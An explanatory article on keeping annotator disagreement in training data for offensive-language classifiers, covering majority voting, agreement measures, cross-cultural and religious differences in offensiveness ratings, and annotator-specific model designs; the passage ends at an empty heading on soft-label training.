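# Annotator-specific and federated models for keeping disagreement in AI training data

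## What is lost when several people's labels are merged into one?

Annotator-specific and federated models are machine-learning methods that learn from several people's judgements without first merging them into one. Researchers have developed them largely for software that decides whether a text is offensive, hateful or sexist. Such software learns from examples that people have labelled, and those people often disagree. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which treats the label most of them chose as correct and drops the others from the data. An annotator-specific model instead predicts how one particular person would label a text. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each train a model on their own data, and a server combines the models without collecting the data. FLEAD, a method from 2024, makes each labeller a client. Interest in both approaches rests on perspectivism,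 the view that disagreement in subjective labelling is information to keep and not only error to remove.

### From guidelines to a classifier

An annotator is a person who labels the examples used to train or test a model. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and wrote guidelines that define sexism, with examples of what does and does not count. Three native speakers of each dialect then marked every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist, which gave a final dataset of 6,731 comments. To catch careless work, the researchers hid 450 comments with an obvious answer among the rest. They also repeated 96 comments to check whether annotators labelled them the same way twice.

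Each comment's majority label is the one that at least two of its three annotators chose. The researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on most of the comments, adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on the remaining comments.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and similar material. It found 48 that settled disagreements by simple majority, 27 that brought in additional annotators, eight that held meetings to reach a decision and nine that discarded disputed items. For 78 of the datasets, the creators reported nothing about the annotators' age, gender, nationality or other background. Labels are also merged in the data that teaches chatbots which of two answers people prefer. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S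 and Plank, 2025), the major public datasets of this kind either use one annotator per example or reduce several annotators' labels to a single consensus label.

A small example shows what the vote removes. Let 1 stand for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive".

| Comment | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority label | Soft label (share offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
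| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Suppose three annotators mark comments as offensive (1) or not offensive (0). A majority vote gives {1,1,1} and {1,1,0} the same label, so a classifier trained on the result cannot learn that anyone disagreed about the second comment. A soft label, the share of annotators who chose each label, restores part of the difference by recording the second comment as 0.67 offensive and 0.33 not offensive. But a comment labeled {1,0,1} gets the same soft label, although a different person dissented. Only disaggregated labels, which record each annotator's choice alongside an identifier for that annotator, show who disagreed.

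The amount at stake can be large. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data all three annotators called 24.3% of the comments sexist, and two of the three called another 18.1% sexist. More than four in ten of the "sexist" majority labels therefore conceal an objection. (The researchers deliberately included more comments that looked sexist than a random sample would hold, so these are not the rates for YouTube as a whole.)

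A practical drawback of disaggregated labels is that most of the possible labels are missing, so a method that learns from individual annotators has to handle the gaps. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) treat the labels as a matrix with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. One of their datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 posts and 18 annotators but only about three labels per post, so roughly 17% of the cells hold a label.

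### Two measures: kappa and macro-F1

Raw agreement is a poor guide to how far annotators share a standard, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement between two annotators and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 30% of comments offensive and agree on 80% of all comments. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to larger groups, and Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators scored 0.53 on it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions,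 a dataset of emotions in online posts, and an agreement score of 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain.

The usual score for a classifier in this field is macro-F1. Of the comments a classifier puts in a class, precision is the share that belong there. Of the comments that belong in the class, recall is the share the classifier puts there. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with rare classes counting as much as common ones. A classifier that labelled every comment in Bazaid and Zubiaga's test "not sexist" would be right about 58% of the time. Its F1 would be about 0.73 on the common class and zero on the other, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.366.

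Researchers normally compute macro-F1 against the majority label. If a comment has the labels {1,1,0}, a model that answers 0 is scored as wrong, even though it agrees with one of the three annotators.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet beginning "In a singular voice, art across the world", which a crowd worker labelled offensive, presumably by accident or without reading it.

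Annotators also disagree when text is ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Oh, that's just perfect," which may be praise or sarcasm. Without the rest of the conversation, a reader can only guess. The paper also illustrates disagreement that comes from different values or experience. One annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not, and each gives the same answer when they see it again.

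That repetition is the heart of Chew and colleagues' distinction. An annotator who has slipped will disown the label on a second look. Over an ambiguous sentence, the same annotator may answer one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A difference of values is stable: both people stand by what they said. In the paper's notation, the label that annotator i believes right for item j is

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

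where μ_j is the reading that the population shares and δ_ij is that annotator's lasting departure from it. Carelessness and ambiguity enter separately, as disturbances on the way from the belief to the recorded label.

Only a difference in values is a contested judgement. A slip does not express the annotator's judgement. Two people who read an ambiguous sentence differently have in effect judged two different sentences, and they may well agree once they see the surrounding conversation. But the annotators of "You're being ridiculous" understand the words in the same way and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to say them, so more care or context would not bring them to agree. Such differences can follow culture or religion, but they can also arise between neighbours.

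Sandri and colleagues had a linguist judge why five crowd workers had disagreed about whether each of 2,574 English tweets was offensive. The linguist attributed 1,699 of the disagreements to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguous wording, 360 to missing information and 12 to sloppy work. The count for sloppy work is low largely because careless workers had already been filtered out. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, who built the original dataset for *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), had placed a test tweet in every batch of five and removed workers who scored below 70% on these tests. The count for subjectivity is less certain than it appears, because the linguist inferred the causes from the texts without questioning the workers, and about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause.

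The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differences between answers they accepted as equally correct, *ToxiREX* reports agreement of at least 72% on every question. A raw disagreement rate can therefore greatly overstate how much people's judgements conflict, although most of the disagreement that remained in this dataset was subjective.

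People are also inconsistent with themselves. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators changed their answers about 25% of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga's carefully chosen annotators were much more consistent, repeating their earlier label in 93.4% of cases. Yet one of the three people who labelled the Moroccan comments called 33.2% of them sexist, while another called 55.3% sexist. All had done well on the hidden test comments, which suggests they were attentive, so the 22-point gap looks like a difference in what they count as sexist. But the test comments were clear cases, so doing well on them doesn't prove this.

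*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in the HateXplain dataset, and that in 42.6% of the disputed test posts they used only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". All the annotators of those posts found them objectionable but disagreed about how serious they were.

### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

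Whether a dissenting label is worth keeping depends partly on what the annotators were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of task. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views, like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply someone else's rule, whatever they think of it.

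They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
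|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the low agreement figures overstate how much people disagree about ordinary posts. The high figure is more impressive for the same reason, since detailed rules produced near-uniform labels even on these divisive posts. A one-sentence definition did not produce such agreement, and annotators who received it seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

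Keeping disagreement makes most sense for descriptive data, where each label records what an annotator thinks and a vote discards the range of opinion the data was meant to capture. In prescriptive data, such as a social media company needs to enforce a published policy, a rule is supposed to determine the answer. A dissenting label suggests that the annotator misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, so it makes sense to correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. Wang and colleagues likewise consider a single label appropriate where the guidelines are meant to have one interpretation, and counterproductive where they invite a range of opinion.

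Prescriptive annotation gives the contested judgement to whoever writes the rule. Röttger and colleagues accept that this can exclude minority beliefs if the people concerned have no part in the writing. Rules also do not settle every case. Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines described eight types of sexism and five types of comment that are not sexist, but their annotators still disagreed on 34.1% of comments. Many datasets fall between the two kinds of task. They give a short definition but do not say clearly whether personal opinion is welcome, so later users cannot be sure what a dissenting label means.

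Perspectivists differ on how much annotator disagreement to keep. Weak perspectivists, in the terms of *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), gather many annotators' labels to build a better single standard. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) summarizes strong perspectivism as the view that several answers can be valid at once and that a model should predict the spread of answers or each group's answer. This view does not extend to factual questions.

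### How a view held by one person in five disappears

Majority voting does more than round off disagreement. It shrinks minority views well below their real share. Suppose 20% of a pool of annotators find a certain kind of remark offensive and the other 80% do not, and that everyone labels consistently. A project draws three annotators at random for each remark. The minority view wins only if at least two of the three hold it:

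- exactly two hold it: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096
- all three hold it: 0.2³ = 0.008

The total is 0.104, so a view that makes up 20% of the individual labels makes up about 10% of the majority labels. On a further 38% of the remarks (3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384), exactly one of the three annotators holds the minority view and is outvoted.

Hiring more annotators makes this worse. The minority view wins about 5.8% of the time with five annotators per remark, and about 1.2% with eleven. The same arithmetic makes voting popular as a way to reduce errors. If 20% were the chance that each annotator makes a mistake, independently of the others, three votes would cut the error rate to 10.4% and five to 5.8%. Because the calculation is the same for mistakes and sincere minority opinions, voting removes both equally well.

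Training on merged labels can remove a minority view entirely. The remarks in the example are all of one kind, yet about a tenth of them are labeled "offensive" and the rest are not, depending on which annotators were drawn. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe this effect for a phrase that appears in two sentences. One set of annotators finds it offensive and another does not, so the merged data contradicts itself even though every annotator was consistent. A classifier given only the text cannot explain the exceptions, so its best strategy is to label every such remark "not offensive". Its decisions then never reflect the view that one person in five holds.

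Disaggregated labels would keep the 20% visible, but only if those people are among the annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues mention a study of tweets about gangs in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled differently from graduate students. People with that experience are scarce on general crowd-work sites, so their opinions may be missing however the labels are combined.

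### Better predictions and preserved views

Early work on language technology treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Later work used it as a signal that could improve a model's performance, which is one reason to keep individual labels. Xu and colleagues trace this shift and argue for a second, separate reason, which is that preserving the variety of human judgement is an end in itself.

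Prediction and preservation need different tests. Prediction improves if training on individual labels gives a higher macro-F1, or a closer match to some other target, than training on majority labels. Disagreement is preserved if the finished system can still show, for example, that a fifth of the annotators would object to a remark, and which ones. A model might train on every annotator's labels, average what it learns and score higher than one trained on majority labels, but leave no way to recover the minority's answer. Giving each annotator a separate output could keep every view without raising macro-F1, since a score computed against the majority label gives no credit for predicting a dissenter correctly.

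## How much do cultures and religions differ over what is offensive?

A minority view may be spread evenly through a population, or it may be the usual opinion in one country or religious community. In the second case, a majority vote among a mixed group of annotators can overrule that whole country or community. Studies that showed the same material to people in many countries have found differences between regions, but much larger ones between individuals in the same place. There is less evidence about annotators' religion, and it does not show that members of one faith agree on what is offensive.

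### One set of comments, eight regions

The broadest data come from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 English comments from social media. The study grouped the countries into eight regions. Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own idea of it.

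At least three people in every region rated each comment, so each comment has at least 24 labels. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the data in *Who and What?* and report an average of about 32. To catch careless work, the researchers who collected the data mixed in five harmless test comments, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and removed anyone who called one of them offensive.

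Participants then filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses 36 statements to measure how much weight a person gives to six moral concerns. These are care (sparing others emotional and physical harm), purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority and loyalty.

The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. Another 40% mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% express a moral sentiment. Agreement on these comments is therefore bound to be lower than on typical social media comments.

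The participants are not typical of their countries either, since all of them reported a high level of English. In many places that favours people with more education, who may differ less across borders than their compatriots. Language could also create differences unrelated to values, for example if non-native speakers were confused by the comments. But participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" more often (about 6% of comments) than those elsewhere (2% to 4%).

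### Agreement within and between regions

Davani and colleagues measured how much people in each region agreed with one another and how much they agreed with everyone outside it. Both scores correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. They divided the first score by the second, so a ratio above 1 means that people agreed more with others in their own region than with outsiders.

| Region | Countries | Agreement within region | Agreement with all others | Ratio |
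|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | Canada, USA | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | Germany, Netherlands, UK | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | Egypt, Qatar, UAE | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | India, Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
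| Sinosphere | China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The ratios for Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so region makes some difference. But people in the Sinosphere agreed with one another no more than with the rest of the world.

The low scores within regions matter more than the ratios. A score of 0.14 is only a little better than chance, so two North Americans often disagreed about these comments. Replacing one of them with someone from another continent lowered the score only to 0.11.

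*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reanalyzed D3CODE and two other datasets, reducing their labels to "offensive" or "not offensive", and found a similar pattern. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Belonging to the same demographic group raised that figure by at most 3.1 percentage points. In D3CODE, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among the labels that one comment received.

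### What three people per region can show

Davani and colleagues list three comments that divided the regions most. Each split them four against four.

| Comment | Regions that voted "offensive" | Regions that voted "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Complains about transgender athletes and students and blames feminism | Arab Culture, Latin America, North America, Oceania | Indian Cultural Sphere, Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
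| Asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law | Arab Culture, Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America, North America | Oceania, Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
| Calls a man a child predator and dares Trump supporters to defend this "Christian" | Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa | Arab Culture, North America, Sinosphere, Western Europe |

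None of the three comments mentions Muslims or Jews, although the researchers also tracked comments about both groups. Latin America voted "offensive" on all three, the Sinosphere and Western Europe on none, and the other five regions' votes varied from comment to comment.

A region's verdict can come from only three people, and if they split two to one, replacing one of them could have reversed it. These votes therefore don't reliably show what whole regions think.

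The same problem affects the study's main measure of disagreement about content. Comments that mention a social group have an average disagreement score of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for comments chosen as likely to be disputed and 0.31 for those that express a moral sentiment. Davani and colleagues define the score in their text as the standard deviation of a comment's labels, but under a related chart they describe it as the standard deviation of the regions' majority votes.

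Suppose that the score does refer to regional votes and that each vote is either 1 (offensive) or 0 (not offensive). If k of the eight regions vote "offensive", the standard deviation is

√[(k/8) × (1 − k/8)].

This gives 0.50 for a four–four split, 0.33 for seven against one and 0 for a unanimous vote. If each region decided by tossing a fair coin, the average would be about 0.46. (A common variant of the formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives an average of 0.50.) The reported 0.47 is therefore close to what random verdicts would produce.

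Chance alone could produce many even splits among the dataset's 1,800 or so comments that mention social groups, even if the annotators did not answer at random. If half the people in every region find a certain comment offensive, all eight regions hold the same mixture of views. But a vote among three people in each region is equally likely to go either way, so the regions will split four–four about 27% of the time. If the share were 40% everywhere, the average score would still be about 0.44.

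If the score refers instead to individual labels, again reduced to yes or no, then 0.47 means that a comment's raters, across all regions, split roughly two to one. Either way, the comparison suggests that comments about social groups are more contested than the others, but it cannot show that the disagreement is between regions.

### Regional averages

Individual comments have too few raters per region for a reliable verdict, but a region's average over thousands of comments is more reliable. If opinion is evenly divided, the share of people who call something offensive has a standard error of about 29 percentage points in a sample of three and about 2 points in a sample of 500, roughly the number in each region. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that averaging over n people divides the variance due to individual quirks by n, while any difference that a group shares stays the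 same size. A small cultural difference that is barely noticeable between two annotators can therefore be clear between two large groups.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), a companion study to D3CODE by the same four researchers, tested such averages on the same participants. Average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 possible pairs of regions. They were highest in Arab Culture (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in the Sinosphere and Oceania (both 0.80). The differences held when the researchers allowed for age, gender, socio-economic status and how they had selected the comments. Giving participants a definition reduced the differences somewhat but did not remove them, which fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that a short definition does little to make annotators agree.

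These tests are good evidence that regions differ in how readily people call a comment offensive. But the gap between the highest and lowest regions is modest, at 0.39 points on a five-point scale, while ratings within a region have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points. In Davani and colleagues' statistical model, differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. A separate model for each region would therefore average away most of the disagreement among its annotators.

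Populations that differ little on average can still disagree more about particular subjects, such as a part of one population's history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that annotators in Japan are less likely than others to call comments offensive, but they also describe a Japanese annotator who objected to a comment on a historically sensitive topic when most people had found the comment acceptable. One annotator is weak evidence, and D3CODE has too few people per region to establish many such cases.

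Single countries can also distort a regional result. Participants in China gave the lowest ratings, below 0.6 on average, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. About two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than in any other country, so Davani and colleagues could not tell whether the low ratings reflect Chinese norms or an unusual group of recruits. The differences between regions remained when they left China out. Cultural similarity to the United States had no significant link with ratings across all 21 countries, but without China, the more similar countries gave significantly lower ratings.

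### Moral concerns within countries

Since country and region left so much unexplained, Davani and colleagues turned to the moral questionnaire. Two of the six concerns, care and purity, accounted for part of the difference between regions. To separate a person's own values from those of the surrounding society, the researchers split each score into two parts:

care of person i = average care in i's country + i's deviation from that average.

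People who scored one point above their country's average on care, which was measured from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The increase for purity was 0.05 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but those of the country averages were not. The researchers conclude that moral values matter far more than geography in what people find offensive.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, that a person's moral concerns help explain ratings among people who live in the same country. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect, but it was not significant because 21 countries are too few for a precise estimate. The individual effects are also small. Two people would have to differ by almost three points on care to match the 0.39-point gap between the most and least sensitive regions. Moral concerns can explain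 only part of the 39.5% of variance, which covers every consistent difference between individuals, including a habit of giving high or low ratings.

The result for care has some independent support. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided D3CODE's annotators into two halves and fitted the same statistical model to each. Care was the only annotator characteristic with a clear effect by itself in both halves. Neither country nor region had one, although being from Egypt or China mattered in combination with other characteristics, such as socio-economic status. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. So even with 2,000 people in each half, the group differences a study detects depend partly on who takes part.

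People with similar moral values do not always agree on what is offensive. Davani and colleagues also sorted the *D3CODE* annotators into six clusters by their questionnaire answers. One cluster, whose members cared little about purity, had an agreement score of 0.18, higher than that of any region. Another, whose members gave low scores to most of the moral concerns, reached only 0.07, and its members agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another. On the whole, the regions were more distinctive than the moral clusters.

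### Memes in five countries

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) avoided two weaknesses of D3CODE. The researchers translated 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin so that people could judge them in their own language, and they worked out how much small groups would disagree by chance. At least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China decided whether a meme was hate speech, and the majority answer became that country's label. The annotators had spent most of their lives in the country and did not identify with a second culture.

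On average, two countries gave a meme the same label 74% of the time. The researchers also repeatedly drew two groups of five annotations for each meme from all the countries combined, and these mixed groups agreed 79% of the time. Small groups therefore disagree about roughly a fifth of the memes even when nationality plays no part, and dividing people by country adds about five percentage points of disagreement. The increase was larger for some pairs, such as the United States and India, which agreed on only 67% of memes. The United States and Germany agreed on 78%, a rate indistinguishable from that of the mixed groups.

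Surprisingly, agreement between countries was highest for memes about religion, which covered Christianity, Islam and Judaism, at 78%. It was lowest for memes in the LGBTQ+ category, at 61%, and the United States and China agreed on only 42% of those. That category covered a single topic, transgender people, and used only three background images, so it is weak evidence about sexual minorities in general.

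The study also gives reason to doubt any simple ranking of countries by how easily people take offence. Chinese annotators labelled 63% of the memes hate speech, the highest share of the five countries, and Americans labelled 51%, the lowest. In D3CODE, however, Chinese participants were the least likely to call comments offensive. The two studies differ in language, medium, question and participants, any of which could explain the reversal.

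Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge more than in values. A meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" counted as hate speech only in Germany, where people remembered a wave of sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015. To find out why India and the United States differed, Bui and colleagues questioned seven people with ties to both. About 54% of the reasons they gave concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Ambiguity accounted for 10% and translation errors for 5%. The researchers asked about memes on which the two countries were already known to differ, which may have encouraged cultural explanations.

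Existing software also matches some countries' judgements better than others'. Bui and colleagues tested five AI models that process images and text, and in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the answers were closest to the American labels. Davani and colleagues found a different pattern for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, whose scores correlated most strongly with majority votes from Latin America and Arab Culture, and least with those from the Sinosphere and Oceania. Noise may be part of the reason, because people in the Sinosphere agreed least among themselves, which makes votes among a few of them harder for any classifier to match.

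### The religion of the text and the religion of the annotator

People discussing religion and offence can confuse the religion a text is about, the religion of the person judging it and the region where that person lives, but claims about each need separate evidence.

Most datasets record only the religion that a text is about. For example, Ramponi et al. (2022), in *Addressing religious hate online*, sorted abusive English and Italian tweets by whether they attacked Christianity, Islam or Judaism. They point out that religious hate depends heavily on the country, including its history and how visible its religious minorities are. But a label such as "anti-Islam" only identifies a tweet's target, so it cannot be used to tell whether Muslims and non-Muslims would judge the tweet differently. The same applies to the comments in D3CODE that mention religions and to the religious memes in Multi3Hate.

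D3CODE does not record annotators' religion, and region is a poor substitute for it. The researchers recruited the Arab Culture group by country of residence. Of its 516 participants, 291 lived in Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign nationals, and Egypt has a large Christian minority. The group's high ratings therefore cannot be attributed to Islam.

Direct evidence about annotators' religion comes mainly from the United States. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels that some 8,000 American crowd workers had given to social media posts. The workers had stated their religion, and the data also identify the group that each post targets. For posts about a given target, the researchers compared the labels from one group of annotators with everyone else's. They used two measures:

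- Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ.
- Intensity shows whether the differences lean one way. It is the number of cases in which the group sees more hate, minus the number in which it sees less, divided by the total of both.

If 20 of 100 comparisons differ, and the group sees more hate in 15 of them and less in 5, prevalence is 0.20 and intensity is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.50.

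Religious annotators tended to see more hate than others did, and atheists tended to see less. This pattern extended beyond posts about religion, and some of the largest gaps for atheists were on posts about people with impaired hearing or sight. Giorgi and colleagues also asked whether people are more alert to attacks on their own group. Members and outsiders differed significantly for 16 of 29 groups, which were defined by characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Members saw more hate than outsiders in ten cases and less in six, and most of the differences were mild. Mormons were one of the exceptions, as their labels on posts about Mormons differed considerably from other people's.

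These results are weaker than the number of labels suggests. The researchers used a fairly lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Their test also treated every label as independent, although each person supplied about 17, so a few unusually strict members could make a small religious group look stricter than it is.

Maurer and colleagues guarded against this by giving each annotator a personal baseline in their model of a subset of the same data, 17,693 labels from 1,385 people. No annotator characteristic, including religion, had a clear effect by itself. The method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed a slight effect of religion, but it would probably have detected a large and general one.

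The researchers traced one apparent effect of religion to sampling. Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to posts with many non-standard words, such as slang, misspellings and words in other scripts. By coincidence, more Hindu annotators had received posts of this kind, and they had tended to rate them as not hateful. The result does not show that Hindus have a distinctive view of hate speech, but a model trained on the data could still learn the coincidence as a religious difference.

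For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a larger American survey, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 20 comments each and asked how important religion was to them. About a third said "not important" and a similar share said "very important". The answers do not distinguish a devout Muslim from a devout Christian. The clearest demographic difference was for people who identified as LGBTQ+, whose odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high with other factors held constant. People who had been harassed were also more likely to call comments toxic. Kumar and colleagues conclude that no single demographic trait or experience determines how people judge comments.

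Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about a sixth of that survey in three separate parts. How important religion was to a person mattered only in combination with whether they wanted the comment removed. This is weak evidence against a general effect of religiosity, because wanting a comment removed is almost the same judgement as calling it toxic. A model that includes the removal answer therefore leaves little for religion to explain.

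Evidence on whether Muslims judge attacks on Muslims differently from other people is even scarcer. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than members did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. For content about Muslims, outsiders gave higher ratings than Muslims about as often as they gave lower ones. Members of a targeted community also disagree among themselves.

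To separate the effects of religion and region, a study would have to compare followers of one religion in several countries, and followers of several religions in one country. D3CODE covers many countries but does not record religion. The data Giorgi and colleagues used record religion, but only for people in the United States.

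## How can one model learn each annotator's judgements?

Most disagreement about offensive text is between individuals, so a method for keeping it has to learn each annotator's judgements. The simplest methods assume that one organisation holds all the labels, with an identifier for each annotator. They differ mainly in how much of the model the annotators share, which affects how well the model learns from people who labelled few examples and whether anyone can look up one annotator's view after training.

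### Separate models and separate outputs

A standard text classifier has two parts, an encoder and a much smaller classification layer. The encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, turns a comment into a list of numbers that represents its content (768 numbers in BERT-base, the encoder that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used). The classification layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the comment is offensive. Training adjusts both parts. In most experiments, the baseline is a classifier of this kind trained on majority labels.

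Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared that baseline with three designs that learn from individual labels:

- An ensemble trains a complete classifier for each annotator, using only that annotator's labels. Eighteen annotators require eighteen encoders.
- A multi-label model has one encoder and one classification layer, which produces a separate yes-or-no probability for each annotator.
- A multi-task model has one encoder and a separate classification layer, or head, for each annotator.

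Each of the three can produce a single answer by taking a majority vote among its predictions. Because the vote comes after training, the individual predictions remain available.

Training counts only the labels that exist. Xu and Jurgens write the quantity to be minimised as

Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ A_i} ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i)),

where A_i is the set of annotators who labelled comment i, y_ij is annotator j's label and p_j(x_i) is the model's prediction for that annotator. The loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label.

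Suppose annotator A labels a comment 1, C labels it 0 and B does not label it. The model's probabilities of "offensive" are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.7, or about 0.58, and B's missing label adds nothing. In a multi-task model, training on this loss leaves B's head unchanged but updates the shared encoder, so later predictions for B change too. Predictions for an annotator with few labels can therefore benefit from the other annotators' labels, which cannot happen in an ensemble.

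With only two possible labels, the multi-label and multi-task designs can represent the same predictions. A head with two outputs that sum to 1 gives the same probability as a single output whose weights are the difference between the head's two sets of weights. Any difference in the two designs' scores must therefore come from the details of training.

### Annotator embeddings

Separate heads become expensive when a dataset has thousands of annotators, many of whom labelled only a few dozen items. An alternative is to share the classification layer as well and to represent each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, call their version AART, for Annotator Aware Representations for Texts. It adds the embedding of annotator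 a to the encoder's representation of text x:

g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a).

The shared layer turns the sum into a prediction. To predict another annotator's label for the same text, the user swaps one embedding for another. Training minimises

L = L_CE + λ Σ_j ‖f(a_j)‖ + α Σ_{j,j′} L_C(j, j′).

L_CE is the cross-entropy over the available labels. The middle term keeps the embeddings small, so that a few labels cannot push an annotator's embedding to an extreme. The last term compares annotators who worked on the same text, pulling their embeddings together if they gave the same label and pushing them apart if they did not. λ and α set the weights of these two terms.

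This design may limit the kind of disagreement that AART can represent. If the shared layer is a single linear one, as the paper's description suggests, its weights w give the score

w·(e(x) + f(a)) = w·e(x) + w·f(a).

The annotator then contributes one number, w·f(a), which raises or lowers the score of every text by the same amount. Such a model can learn that one annotator is stricter than another, but not that one is stricter about religion and the other about gender. Suppose annotator A objects only to the first of two comments, and annotator C objects only to the second. A's labels require the first comment to score higher, while C's require the second to score higher. Separate heads can fit both annotators because each head has its own weights.

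Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, tested a different way to use embeddings. They add a special marker for the annotator, called a user token, to the text before it enters the encoder. The encoder processes the marker together with the words, so the annotator's identity can change the effect of particular words and not only the overall threshold. (A large language model can also receive an annotator's past labels in its prompt, without any further training.)

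### Soft-label training

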